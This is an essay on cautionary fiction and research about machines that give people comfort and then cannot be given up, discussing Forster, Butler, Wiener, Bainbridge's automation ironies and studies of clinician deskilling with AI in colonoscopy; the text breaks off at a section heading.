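# Cautionary fiction about machines that give people what they want and cannot be given up

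## What these stories are and where they came from

Cautionary fiction about machines that give people what they want is a strand of science fiction and philosophical fable. In these stories, people accept a machine because it really does provide comfort, safety, good advice or pleasure, and later they cannot give it up or no longer want to. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is the best-known early example. Later ones include Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." (1947) and Scott Alexander's "The Whispering Earring" (2012). The strand has no settled name, but "temptation story" is a convenient term for a story in which people accept a machine because it gives them what they want, and accepting it leads to harm.

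In the usual plot, someone or something offers a benefit, people accept it and rely on it more and more, it becomes impossible to give up, and eventually someone notices.

### The plot without a machine

The plot is much older than the machines. In Homer's *Odyssey* (A. T. Murray's 1919 translation), bad winds drive Odysseus's ships for nine days, and on the tenth they reach the land of the Lotus-eaters. He sends two men and a herald inland to learn who lives there. The Lotus-eaters intend no harm and give them some lotus to taste. Whoever eats it wants to stay and keep eating, and no longer wants to report back or sail home. Odysseus drags the weeping men to the ships, ties them under the benches, and hurries everyone else aboard before they can try it too.

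Homer includes all five steps, though he covers reliance and the loss of the exit in about a sentence. The men could still row home, since their ships are on the beach, but they no longer want to leave. Odysseus, who has not eaten the lotus, makes the discovery. The men never find out that anything is wrong, and to them the disaster is being rescued. Odysseus also tells the story, and he gives no argument that going home is better than staying because he assumes his listeners know it. A lotus-eater could fairly ask him for one.

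### Automation, agency and dependence

Automation means handing a person's task to a machine. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), gives a small example in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). A boy tending one of Newcomen's early steam engines had to pull a string to work a valve. He was lazy, so he tied the string to a moving part of the engine, which then worked the valve for him.

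Agency is the capacity to form one's own aims, decide between options and act on the decision. The boy gave up only a little of the acting. A machine can also take over the deciding. Wiener suspected that the United States and Russia were toying with learning machines that would decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The lotus goes further and changes a person's aims.

People depend on a machine when they can't give it up without unbearable hardship. The boy could have gone back to pulling the string. A mine that had dismissed all its boys and dug deeper than hand-worked pumps could drain would have found it harder to go back. "Unbearable" is vague, and probably has to be. Dependence is also not harmful in itself, since someone with a pacemaker depends on it completely and is usually glad to have it. A story about dependence therefore still needs to show what is bad about it. George Orwell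 compared the machine to a drug, "useful, dangerous, and habit-forming", in a line quoted by an Aberystwyth University essay on machines in fiction.

### Revolts, literal wishes and tyrannies

Many of the most famous stories about dangerous machines are of another kind. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", the artificial workers rebel and destroy their masters. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) follows that plot down to the *Terminator* films and the series *Westworld*. Now, the people in *R.U.R.* also accepted the robots because they were useful, so one might think the play meets the definition. Whether it does depends on how strictly one reads "the harm comes through that acceptance". Suppose the robots had gone on working exactly as advertised: no massacre. Suppose the lotus goes on working as advertised: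 the men still never go home. In a temptation story, harm remains when the machine works perfectly. (Čapek does include a strand of this, since his women stop bearing children once robots do all the work, but the revolt gets there first. Forster's story is awkward in the other direction, because his Machine breaks down, though a good deal of what he objects to is already in place while it runs.)

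Wiener's own warning retells a different story, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a horror story in which an old soldier shows an English family a dried paw that grants three wishes. The father wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where the son works reports that the son has died in an accident there and that the firm, admitting no responsibility, offers the parents £200. They wish him back, hear a knocking in the dark, and use the last wish to send away whatever is at the door. Wiener concludes that magic is literal-minded and "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected learning machines to behave the same way. A machine set to win a war game would win it even by exterminating its own side, unless the programmer had included survival in the definition of victory. In a newsletter essay, Samuel Arbesman reads the passage as an early discussion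 of AI alignment, the problem of getting machines to pursue what people intend.

The father in "The Monkey's Paw" realizes at once that he never wanted £200 on those terms, whereas the sailors who ate the lotus got what they wanted and had no complaint. This difference matters a great deal for the remedy. Wiener's remedy was feedback. We normally pursue a goal in stages, compare each stage with what we hoped for, and turn back before it is too late if the comparison goes badly. He would not have wanted to ride in a self-steering car without a handle for taking over. That is good advice for a monkey's paw, but it fails in a temptation story because the person doing the comparing is satisfied at every stage and so never takes over, even though they could.

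The two plots overlap. One could say that the lotus-eater should have asked for lotus plus a lasting wish to go home, which would make a temptation story a monkey's paw story where the overlooked condition concerns the wisher. "With Folded Hands ...", whose robots carry out a protective instruction to the letter, is a borderline case for this reason. But Wiener also disagreed with the tellers of temptation stories about what machines would offer. He thought machines would make supreme demands on human honesty and intelligence, and that anyone hoping for a "comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance would be disappointed. Temptation stories assume that machines can provide a life of ease and explore what it does to people.

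He did clearly see the temptation to put the responsibility for a terrible decision somewhere else, which has little to do with comfort. Castaways draw lots to settle whom they will eat, and an army issues a few blank cartridges to a firing squad. A machine that nobody fully understands and everyone presumes to be objective serves the same purpose. So "what they want" in the definition has to include relief from deciding as well as ease and pleasure.

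Political dystopias differ from temptation stories because their rulers control people through force instead of pleasure. In Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, written in 1920, people have numbers for names and live in glass houses where they may draw the curtains for only one hour a day. The State lobotomises rebels to remove their imaginations. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the state watches people through surveillance devices instead of glass walls.

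Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is harder to place because it fits the plot only from reliance onward. Its citizens have leisure, casual sex and a drug for every bad mood, and hardly any of them want out. Aberystwyth University's essay quotes Huxley's foreword, where he describes a really efficient totalitarian state as one whose rulers need not coerce their slaves, "because they love their servitude". Like the lotus-eaters, the citizens stay because they don't want to leave, but they were never offered this life and never chose it. The state grows them in bottles and conditions them from the nursery on to like what they are going to get. In the novel's back-history, the Controllers first used machine guns and gas on people who held out, then changed method because conditioning worked better. Conquest followed by breeding therefore takes the place of temptation.

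This mismatch shows a weakness in the definition. Any temptation that outlasts a generation starts to look like Huxley's world, because the grandchildren of the people who accepted it never made that choice themselves. Forster's heroine, for example, has heard the hum of the Machine since birth. It seems reasonable to count such a story as long as somebody once accepted the arrangement for its benefits. Whether an ancestor's acceptance matters much to the people now living under the arrangement is a separate and less comfortable question.

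### Four hopes and their fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works about AI and sorted their hopes and fears into four pairs. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave and Dihal worked with Coughlan, a colleague at the BBC, to survey 1,078 people in the UK. Those who had heard of AI read a one-sentence version of each hope and fear, in random order and without being shown the pairing, and rated each sentence from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table gives the share who rated each sentence 8 to 10, then the share who rated it 1 to 3.

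| Hope | Excited / concerned | Paired fear | Excited / concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | 25% / 21% | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | 8% / 38% |
| Ease: a life free of work | 29% / 13% | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | 8% / 51% |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | 11% / 30% | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | 8% / 51% |
| Dominance: power over others | 17% / 34% | Uprising: AI turns against us | 7% / 45% |

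For Cave and Dihal, whether a hope turns into its paired fear depends on control. They describe the pairs as "mediated by the notion of control" and argue that the conditions for fulfilling each hope also make the bad future possible. Participants in the Royal Society's workshops similarly thought that perceived control largely determines whether someone sees AI as promising or frightening. One analysis of a collection of over 100,000 film subtitles found that control, or the loss of it, recurs in films about AI.

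In stories about dominance and uprising, control is easy to define because the weapon either obeys its owner or does not. Stories about ease and gratification need a different definition, because the machine may obey to the very end. The lotus-eaters lose control of their lives without the lotus gaining any. The natural solution is to count the ability to stop using a machine as part of controlling it, which makes losing control nearly the same as becoming dependent.

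Two of the pairs in Cave and Dihal's scheme, ease/obsolescence and gratification/alienation, cover most temptation stories. Ease includes machines that do people's work and, by extension, make their decisions. Gratification includes simulated pleasures and artificial friends who are better company than other people. Dominance/uprising belongs to the revolt plot, and immortality is a separate temptation. No pair is devoted to protection. The scheme puts security under dominance, where it means weapons and defence, which is different from a robot that won't let its owner climb a ladder.

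In the survey's oddest result, nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited about the sentence for gratification, which described AI as "the perfect friend", always there to listen and ready to meet every desire. Cave and colleagues meant the sentence to be positive, and they take the result to mean that respondents saw the darker scenario behind the cheerful wording. They may be right, but some respondents may simply have found the idea creepy or remembered a film, and answers on a ten-point scale don't show which. The matching 51% figures for obsolescence and alienation are also hard to interpret, because the researchers admit that they blurred the two. The obsolescence sentence mentioned over-reliance but also the replacement of people in "relationships and socialising", which was supposed to come under alienation. The survey also took place several years before millions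 of people had a chatbot to talk to, so respondents were reacting to an idea.

Both the works and the respondents come from a narrow part of the world. The four pairs describe English-language Western stories, and Cave and colleagues cite evidence that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars, who felt that the dominant stories swing between threat and a short-sighted faith in technical solutions, and leave out ordinary uses such as cooking, cleaning or care. As the researchers say, these are insiders' impressions, not a count of the stories. Temptation stories partly avoid this criticism because the same machine is both the solution and the threat, but they don't avoid it entirely, because the machine nearly always does all of the work or supplies all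 of the pleasure.

### From utopia to online parable

Edward Bellamy's enormously popular novel *Looking Backward* (1888) described a utopia organised like one giant factory, in which everyone served a fixed number of years and was then free. William Morris disliked it and replied with *News from Nowhere* (1890), where machines do only the work that would be irksome by hand. H. G. Wells took up the optimistic side again in *A Modern Utopia* (1905), and Forster wrote "The Machine Stops" against Wells. The worry about whether machines would serve people or people would serve machines was older than all these works. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, finds it in Samuel Butler, who later wrote *Erewhon* (1872). The *SF Encyclopedia*'s entry on automation calls the history of modern utopian thought very largely a loss of faith in utopia through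 automation. That is probably too strong, since wars and revolutions also contributed, but the entry usefully distinguishes the fear that people who rely on machines will become automatic themselves from the fear that they will be helpless if the machines ever stop.

American magazines of the 1920s to 1940s published both hopeful and doubtful stories about machines that provide for people. Hugo Gernsback, the editor and writer, celebrated mechanical plenty, while his contemporaries expressed doubts in "The Threat of the Robot" (David H. Keller, 1929), "Paradise and Iron" (Miles J. Breuer, 1930) and "The City of the Living Dead" (Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt, 1930). John W. Campbell's "Twilight" (1934) and "The Machine" (1935) followed, then "The Twonky" (1942) by Henry Kuttner and C. L. Moore, Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) and Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947).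 Several writers who worked with Campbell after he became an editor, however, argued that robots and computers would be a great asset if people learned to use them responsibly. Williamson reversed his own moral in the ending of *The Humanoids* (1949), and in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) computers run the world economy, and famine and war have ended.

Since about 2010 the form has also appeared online, on blogs and fan-fiction sites, often among readers who already argue about AI and ethics. "The Whispering Earring" is a couple of pages long. *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by the pseudonymous Iceman, is a novella that borrows the world of *My Little Pony*. Forster's civilisation dies when its machinery fails, but the devices in these two stories keep doing what they promise, and the reader has to work out what, if anything, has gone wrong.

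## Dependence and the loss of skill

In Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), the machinery breaks down and nearly everyone dies. Machinery often breaks down without ending a civilisation, but Forster's explanation is that people had lost the abilities they needed to survive a breakdown by living comfortably for so long.

### The story

E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" appeared in the *Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909. It is set in a far future where people live underground, one to a room, and a worldwide system called the Machine supplies their cities with air, light and food. Vashti's room has an armchair, a reading-desk and many buttons. One button produces food, another a hot bath and another literature, and the armchair moves her around the room. She knows several thousand people but meets hardly any of them, and she gives ten-minute lectures on the history of music to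 people who listen from their own rooms. Forster calls her a "swaddled lump of flesh". She would like a smaller bed, but beds are the same size all over the world, and a different size would require vast alterations to the Machine.

Vashti's son Kuno lives on the other side of the earth. He appears on a glowing plate and asks her to visit him in person, which seems pointless to her because she can already see him. She eventually agrees and spends two days in an air-ship, a relic of an earlier age that still flies because keeping the service is easier than stopping it. As the passengers board, a man drops his copy of the Book of the Machine, the manual that lists a button for every need. The floor at home would have lifted it back to him, but this one does not, and instead of picking it up he feels his arm muscles to see how they failed. Vashti treads on the pages. During the flight she sees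 the Himalayas, the Caucasus and Greece, gets no ideas from any of them, and covers the window each time.

Kuno has been to the surface without a permit, by what he calls "a way of my own". The Central Committee has threatened him with Homelessness, which means expulsion into the outer air and, everyone believes, death. He began by walking up and down the railway platform outside his room until he was tired, which taught him again what "near" and "far" mean. Then he exercised until he could hang by his hands and hold a pillow at arm's length for several minutes. In a tunnel he found an old ventilation shaft, climbed it in the dark and jumped for a handle he couldn't see. The stopper at the top blew out and left him bleeding in a grassy hollow in Wessex, where he could breathe only because the air escaping from below collected around him. He saw some low hills at sunset. Then the Mending Apparatus,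 a mass of long white worms that repairs gaps, came up the shaft and dragged him back along with the ferns and brushwood. He says a woman came out of the twilight to help him and one of the worms killed her. Vashti decides he is mad and goes home.

Some years later the authorities abolish respirators, the breathing masks that people need on the surface. A few lecturers complain and then give way. Religion also returns, though people avoid calling it that. They pray to the Machine through whichever part impresses them most, such as the lifts or the Book, and anyone who won't accept a minimum creed risks Homelessness. When Kuno tells his mother that the Machine is stopping, she laughs.

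The first faults are small: gasping sighs in the music, mouldy fruit, bath water that stinks. One night the beds fail to appear anywhere in the world, and the committee responsible for repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. The light dims and the air turns foul. Finally the communication system fails, and the hum that Vashti has heard since birth stops. The silence alone kills thousands. Vashti finds Kuno among the dying in the tunnel outside her door, and he tells her that he has spoken to people on the surface and loved them, and that humanity has learnt its lesson. An air-ship then crashes through the city and kills them both.

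Forster was answering Wells, and he later named Butler's *Erewhon* as a book that had influenced him. He concedes an unusual amount to the optimists, granting them the fast travel, instant communication and end to drudgery they expected. But he disputes their assumption that the people enjoying all this would still be as energetic and curious as the people who built it. In his story, fast travel has made Peking just like Shrewsbury and every other place, so there is no longer any reason to go anywhere. Pilots once raced westward to keep pace with the sun, and after they failed people lost interest in the sky.

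### What people in the story cannot do without

The most obvious dependence is physical. Vashti has no teeth or hair, breathes manufactured air, and totters when she has to walk. Her body has even come to need the Machine's hum. But in Forster's story, officials also examine every infant at birth and kill those who seem likely to be strong, and they refuse Kuno's request to become a father because they don't want more of his type. So the population is weak partly because of selective breeding, not only because of comfort.

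Practical dependence is the inability to do ordinary things that a button usually does. The man who drops his Book suffers from it, and so does Vashti when she cannot understand what Kuno means by saying that he found his own way out. The air-ship attendant is an exception. Her job requires her to speak to passengers in person, so she has kept some of the old directness. When Vashti stumbles, the attendant puts out a hand to steady her, and then has to apologise for it.

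The lecturers depend on one another for ideas. "Beware of first-hand ideas!" says the most advanced of them, who recommends learning about the French Revolution through a chain of ten commentators. His colleagues had complained that without respirators they could no longer visit their subjects, but they stopped when they found that a lecture on the sea was just as stimulating if they compiled it from earlier lectures. This reliance on second-hand ideas has practical consequences. Vashti is sure that no life higher than ferns and grass survives on the surface, because no air-ship has detected any and no lecturer has dealt with it. But air-ship passengers pull down the blinds and lecturers repeat other lecturers, so neither is likely to discover any. If Kuno is right about the people he met, the civilisation dies in the mistaken belief that it has nowhere to go.

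Finally, no one understands the Machine as a whole. The people who did left full directions before they died, and each of their successors has mastered only a portion. Exercise would not cure this, nor would one person's curiosity, because everyone could be competent at their own part and still not know how the parts fit together. When the lights start to fail, the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with a power station in France.

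### The argument and its gaps

Stated as an argument, the story comes to something like this:

1. Abilities that people don't use decay.
2. The machine removes the occasions for using them.
3. The machine can fail.
4. So reliance on the machine creates a danger, and the danger grows without anyone seeing it.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. They show that a failure would do more damage as time goes on, but danger also depends on how likely a failure is. If *p* is the yearly chance of a failure and *L* is the damage it would do, the expected yearly loss is *p* × *L*. Loss of skill raises *L*, but better engineering lowers *p*. If engineers cut failures from one a decade to one a century, people are worse off on average only if each failure does more than ten times as much damage as before. In Forster's story the failure kills nearly everyone, which makes almost any *p* look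 too high. Most real machines could do far less harm by stopping.

Forster uses a long comedy of complaints to explain why people don't see the danger, since the story's premises alone would not hide it. When the music begins to sigh, Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix it shortly. She threatens to go to the Central Committee and learns that it accepts complaints only through the committee she is complaining about. That committee also refuses to tell her whether others have complained, so each listener knows only her own grievance and nobody can see the pattern. After a while Vashti stops minding and hears the sighs as part of the melody. Her friend gets used to a jarring noise that may be in the wall or in her own head.

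In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people tolerate the bath water because they compare it with last week's rather than with what it was like before the trouble began. Wiener's advice to check each stage against what one had hoped for would fail here because people revise their hopes to match what they get. They stop adapting when the beds fail, because nobody can get used to not sleeping, but by then nothing is left that can repair the Mending Apparatus.

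These scenes hide the Machine's decline. People's own decline is hidden more simply, because they never have to lift anything. The man on the gangway learns that his arm has weakened only because he happens to be in one of the few places where the floor doesn't lift things for him.

### Bainbridge's operators

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, reached much the same conclusion from industrial control rooms and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote about the operators who remain after designers have automated a plant. She argued that designers tend to see operators as unreliable and want to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers couldn't think how to automate. In practice, operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

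An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. This manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may be a beginner again when he has to take over. He can't easily tell whether the swinging comes from a fault or from his own clumsiness. He also needs more than ordinary skill, because something has probably gone wrong with the process. And he lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, which nobody can do in an emergency.

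Watching the machine is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working, and Bainbridge was prepared to recommend alarms on alarms. Forster's Mending Apparatus has the same flaw. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Worse, automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for it until the fault becomes too large to correct, so Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. In "The Machine Stops", the citizens hide the faults themselves by adapting to them.

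Bainbridge's evidence supports the claim that manual skills decay without use and that knowledge becomes harder to retrieve the less often people use it. But Vashti never had these abilities. In addition to "deskilling", the European Society for Organ Transplantation's position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, uses the term "never-skilling" for clinicians who rely on AI before they have learned the work. Bainbridge reported a similar worry that the first automated plants, which former manual operators monitored, relied on skills the next generation would not have. Never-skilling seems to me the more serious of the two problems for Forster's argument.

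 Kuno recovers his muscles by exercising day after day, but nobody can practise their way back to knowledge that no living person has.

A machine may not have to remove the occasions for practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator. Neither is a complete answer, since no one can simulate a fault that no one has thought of. She did not think written procedures could make up for this either, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. The Book of the Machine, which has instructions for every contingency, is a good example of such procedures.

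She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The operators apparently preferred the harder job to the easy one. Temptation stories rarely include a whole group of people who resist the machine as Kuno does.

Machines can obviously fail, but Forster also assumes that everything fails together and nobody can repair it, which depends on there being one Machine for the whole planet. Bainbridge's argument does not depend on such a collapse. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. This is the same trade between *p* and *L*. Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues,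 2012) used case studies from three domains to identify where her ironies persisted.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

A direct test of the argument needs people who were good at something, then worked with a machine, and then had to manage without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied such a group at four centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the system was on for some dates and off for others.

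Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the system. The 1,443 examinations they compared were done by 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

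Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The finding is worth taking seriously, but nobody randomised doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might be responsible. Budzyń and colleagues could not test this by checking whether doctors spent less time looking as they withdrew the camera, because they had no data on withdrawal time.

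The results for examinations with AI are also odd. Doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before it arrived. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% was not statistically significant, but a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had put the benefit of AI at about 8 percentage points, so one would expect the assisted rate to be well above the old one. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them were already doing worse when they worked without AI. That could be right, but another possibility is that something about the patients or the pace of work lowered both rates.

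The later group contained more men, which should have raised the rate, but was also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), so any adenomas doctors missed were apparently not the most worrying kind. The fall was largest at the two centres that started with the highest rates, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

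Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be a poor name for it. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on clinical expertise, describes one family of accounts in which machines take over a task and clinicians' skill weakens because they have fewer chances to repeat it and be corrected. The Polish doctors had not lost many of those chances. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and the number of examinations without AI differed by less than a fifth between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI makes doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide alone. A doctor who has stopped searching the corners of the screen because a box usually appears has changed a habit, and might change it back within a week, though patients examined before then could still be harmed.

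The Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure doesn't need a laboratory result, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

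| Study and doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, with AI still in use on other days |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after removal of AI |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after removal of AI |

Neither Norwegian group differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues propose that the Polish effect may be temporary, present while doctors still use AI on other days and gone once they no longer have it. That fits a changed habit. But the experienced doctors in Norway got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. The inexperienced doctors were still learning. Nearly two years passed between their first examination in the study and the average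 one in the last phase, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) is harder to reconcile with the temporary-effect theory. Okumura and colleagues analysed 4,712 patients seen between 2021 and 2023 at a single centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, the doctors were exposed to AI throughout, but detection in the rooms without it did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of skill loss other than the Polish study, which it called an early signal. Given the Norwegian results, that is about the strongest description the study supports.

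The Polish study illustrates one part of Forster's argument. The fall in the unassisted rate came to light because a trial kept switching the AI off. A hospital that left it on all the time would have had no unassisted rate to measure, and any decline would have gone unnoticed until the system went down.

### Writing, calculators and what to fall back on

This complaint is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells of the god Theuth offering writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will trust external marks and stop exercising their memories. They will hear about many things, learn little, and seem wiser than they are. Writing succeeded anyway, and the king's objection survives because Plato wrote it down. Parents and teachers later said similar things about pocket calculators.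 One might reasonably conclude that the argument is flawed, since it would also have condemned writing.

But Thamus may well have been right about memory. Few people today can recite an epic, and most would need long practice to do it. We accepted that loss in exchange for something better. The example therefore challenges the inference from "people have lost a skill" to "people are in danger", not the claim that unused abilities fade. Whether that inference holds depends on which skill was lost and what happens when the tool isn't available.

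Calculators fail one at a time. Someone whose battery dies can borrow another or use a pencil, and the worst outcome is usually a delay, so losing the ability to do long division quickly matters little. It is worse to lose the sense that an answer is ten times too big, because people need it to catch their own typing errors even when the calculator is working perfectly. Relying on writing is safer still than relying on a calculator, since thousands of copies don't all burn at once. Forster's citizens, by contrast, all depend on a single Machine, and they have lost the skills they would need to notice a fault in it, repair it, or live without it.

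A fallback also has a drawback. The transplant society recommends periodic "AI-off" practice, which resembles Bainbridge's hands-on period in each shift. For colonoscopy, this means examining some patients without AI so that their doctor stays in practice. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which detection was significantly higher with AI, whatever the doctor's skill. If that benefit is real, patients examined on AI-off days are more likely to have an adenoma missed, for the sake of patients who might one day arrive during a breakdown. A hospital whose system almost never failed might sensibly let the unaided skill decline, much as we did with reciting epics, but a hospital with frequent failures should not. Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that their result does not mean doctors should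 avoid AI.

Forster's people make a mistake when they abolish respirators. The decision seems reasonable at the time because only a few eccentrics and lecturers use them, visits to the surface yield no ideas, and the Machine has never stopped. An unused fallback seems wasteful until people need it, and by then nobody remembers how to make one.

The door of Vashti's room still opens when everything else has stopped, because it works on a simple hinge with no connection to the power station in France. Outside, she finds a dark tunnel full of people, some shouting for respirators and others fighting around the electric bells to summon trains that cannot come.

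## Why there may be no way back

A change is irreversible when returning to the earlier way of life is impossible, would mean giving up too much, or no longer appeals to anyone. The people in Forster's tunnel are an example of the first case, since they would go back to the surface if they could. The sailors who ate the lotus are an example of the last, because they don't want to go home even though they could.

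There may be no way back for at least five reasons. People may have lost the skills they needed for their old life, as in "The Machine Stops". They may have lost its infrastructure, as in Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008), where rubbish has buried the Earth. Whoever stops using the machine first may lose out to competitors, a worry in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). The machine may have changed what people want, as the lotus did. Or it may stop them from leaving, as the robots do in "With Folded Hands ...".

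The remedy depends on the cause. One stubborn person can relearn a skill, and a town can rebuild a mill, but nobody can escape competition alone. Ten firms might all want to be rid of a machine, and each might keep it because the other nine have it. People whose wants have changed see no problem to solve, whereas people behind a locked door at least know they are trapped.

Irreversibility isn't always bad. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes "lock-in", in which an established choice becomes hard to reverse, often because of sunk costs, routine and the need to coordinate rather than because it was the best choice. Railway gauges are one example in the paper. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped to make one of them standard. A railway that went back to its old gauge today could not exchange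 trains with its neighbours, but hardly anyone regrets being unable to switch back. A temptation story therefore has to show that people have lost something worth going back for.

### Butler's argument

Samuel Butler was a young Englishman living in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". In it he asked what would succeed humanity as the ruler of the earth and answered that people were building their successor themselves. He expanded the argument in *Erewhon*, whose narrator finds an isolated country that has banned most machinery. Three chapters, "The Book of the Machines", give the narrator's extracts from the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to adopt the ban.

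Put together, the letter and the treatise argue roughly as follows:

1. People adopt each new machine freely, because it is useful.
2. Each one makes them a little more dependent on machines and puts more of them to work tending machines.
3. No single step is big enough to alarm anyone.
4. So the steps add up to bondage before people notice.
5. By then, giving up the machines would cost many lives.
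6. So people should destroy what they can while it is still possible.

People clearly adopt machines because they are useful, and Butler begins his letter by congratulating his generation on its improvements. It is more doubtful that they adopt them freely. According to the treatise, a man who stops encouraging the better machines and scrapping the worse ones will fall behind his competitors and may even die as a result. He chooses the new machine under pressure from competition, much as a shopkeeper does when he matches a rival's prices.

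To support its claim about tending machines, the treatise lists the colliers, coal merchants, train drivers and ships that keep engines supplied with coal, and raises the question of whether more people now look after machinery than look after other people. But the coal also heated houses, and the colliers drew wages. Their work didn't obviously make them the machines' servants, just as a farmer who milks a cow isn't obviously the cow's servant.

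Butler thinks people and machines depend on each other. Machines need us to feed them, repair them and build their successors, so he expects them to treat us as kindly as we treat our horses and dogs, and thinks we would probably be better off under them than we are now. He also claims that eating meat has added far more to animals' happiness than it has taken away, which suggests he is not entirely serious. He jokes that the human race would like nothing more than "a fertile union between two steam engines", but if machines could ever reproduce by themselves, they would have no further reason to look after us.

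The step from small changes to bondage is the weakest part of the argument. The treatise predicts that bondage will arrive quietly and that people's wishes will never clash with the machines' sharply enough to start a fight. That explains why nobody would object, but not why the changes would lead to bondage, because small steps in one direction need not go far. Someone who walks half the remaining distance to a cliff every day never reaches the edge. Whether Butler's small changes end in bondage depends on how big they are and whether anything resists them, and he gives no reason to think that nothing will.

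His argument about what would happen if people stopped using steam power is much stronger. Steam had allowed the population to grow, so the treatise argues that suddenly withdrawing it would not restore the life people had before. It would be as though the population had doubled overnight with no extra food. Forster needs his characters to become feeble and ignorant, but this argument holds even if people can still plough as well as their grandfathers did, because there are now too many of them to feed without steam.

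The letter ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. Butler says that anyone who calls this impossible proves that our servitude has already begun. But the impossibility would prove only that we depend on machines. Most of us would starve without farming, yet few people conclude that farming has enslaved us. To show servitude, Butler would also have to show that the needs of machines conflict with those of people, and that people lose. His argument also leaves out the possibility that we could destroy the machines but have sensibly decided to keep them.

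### The Erewhonians' answer

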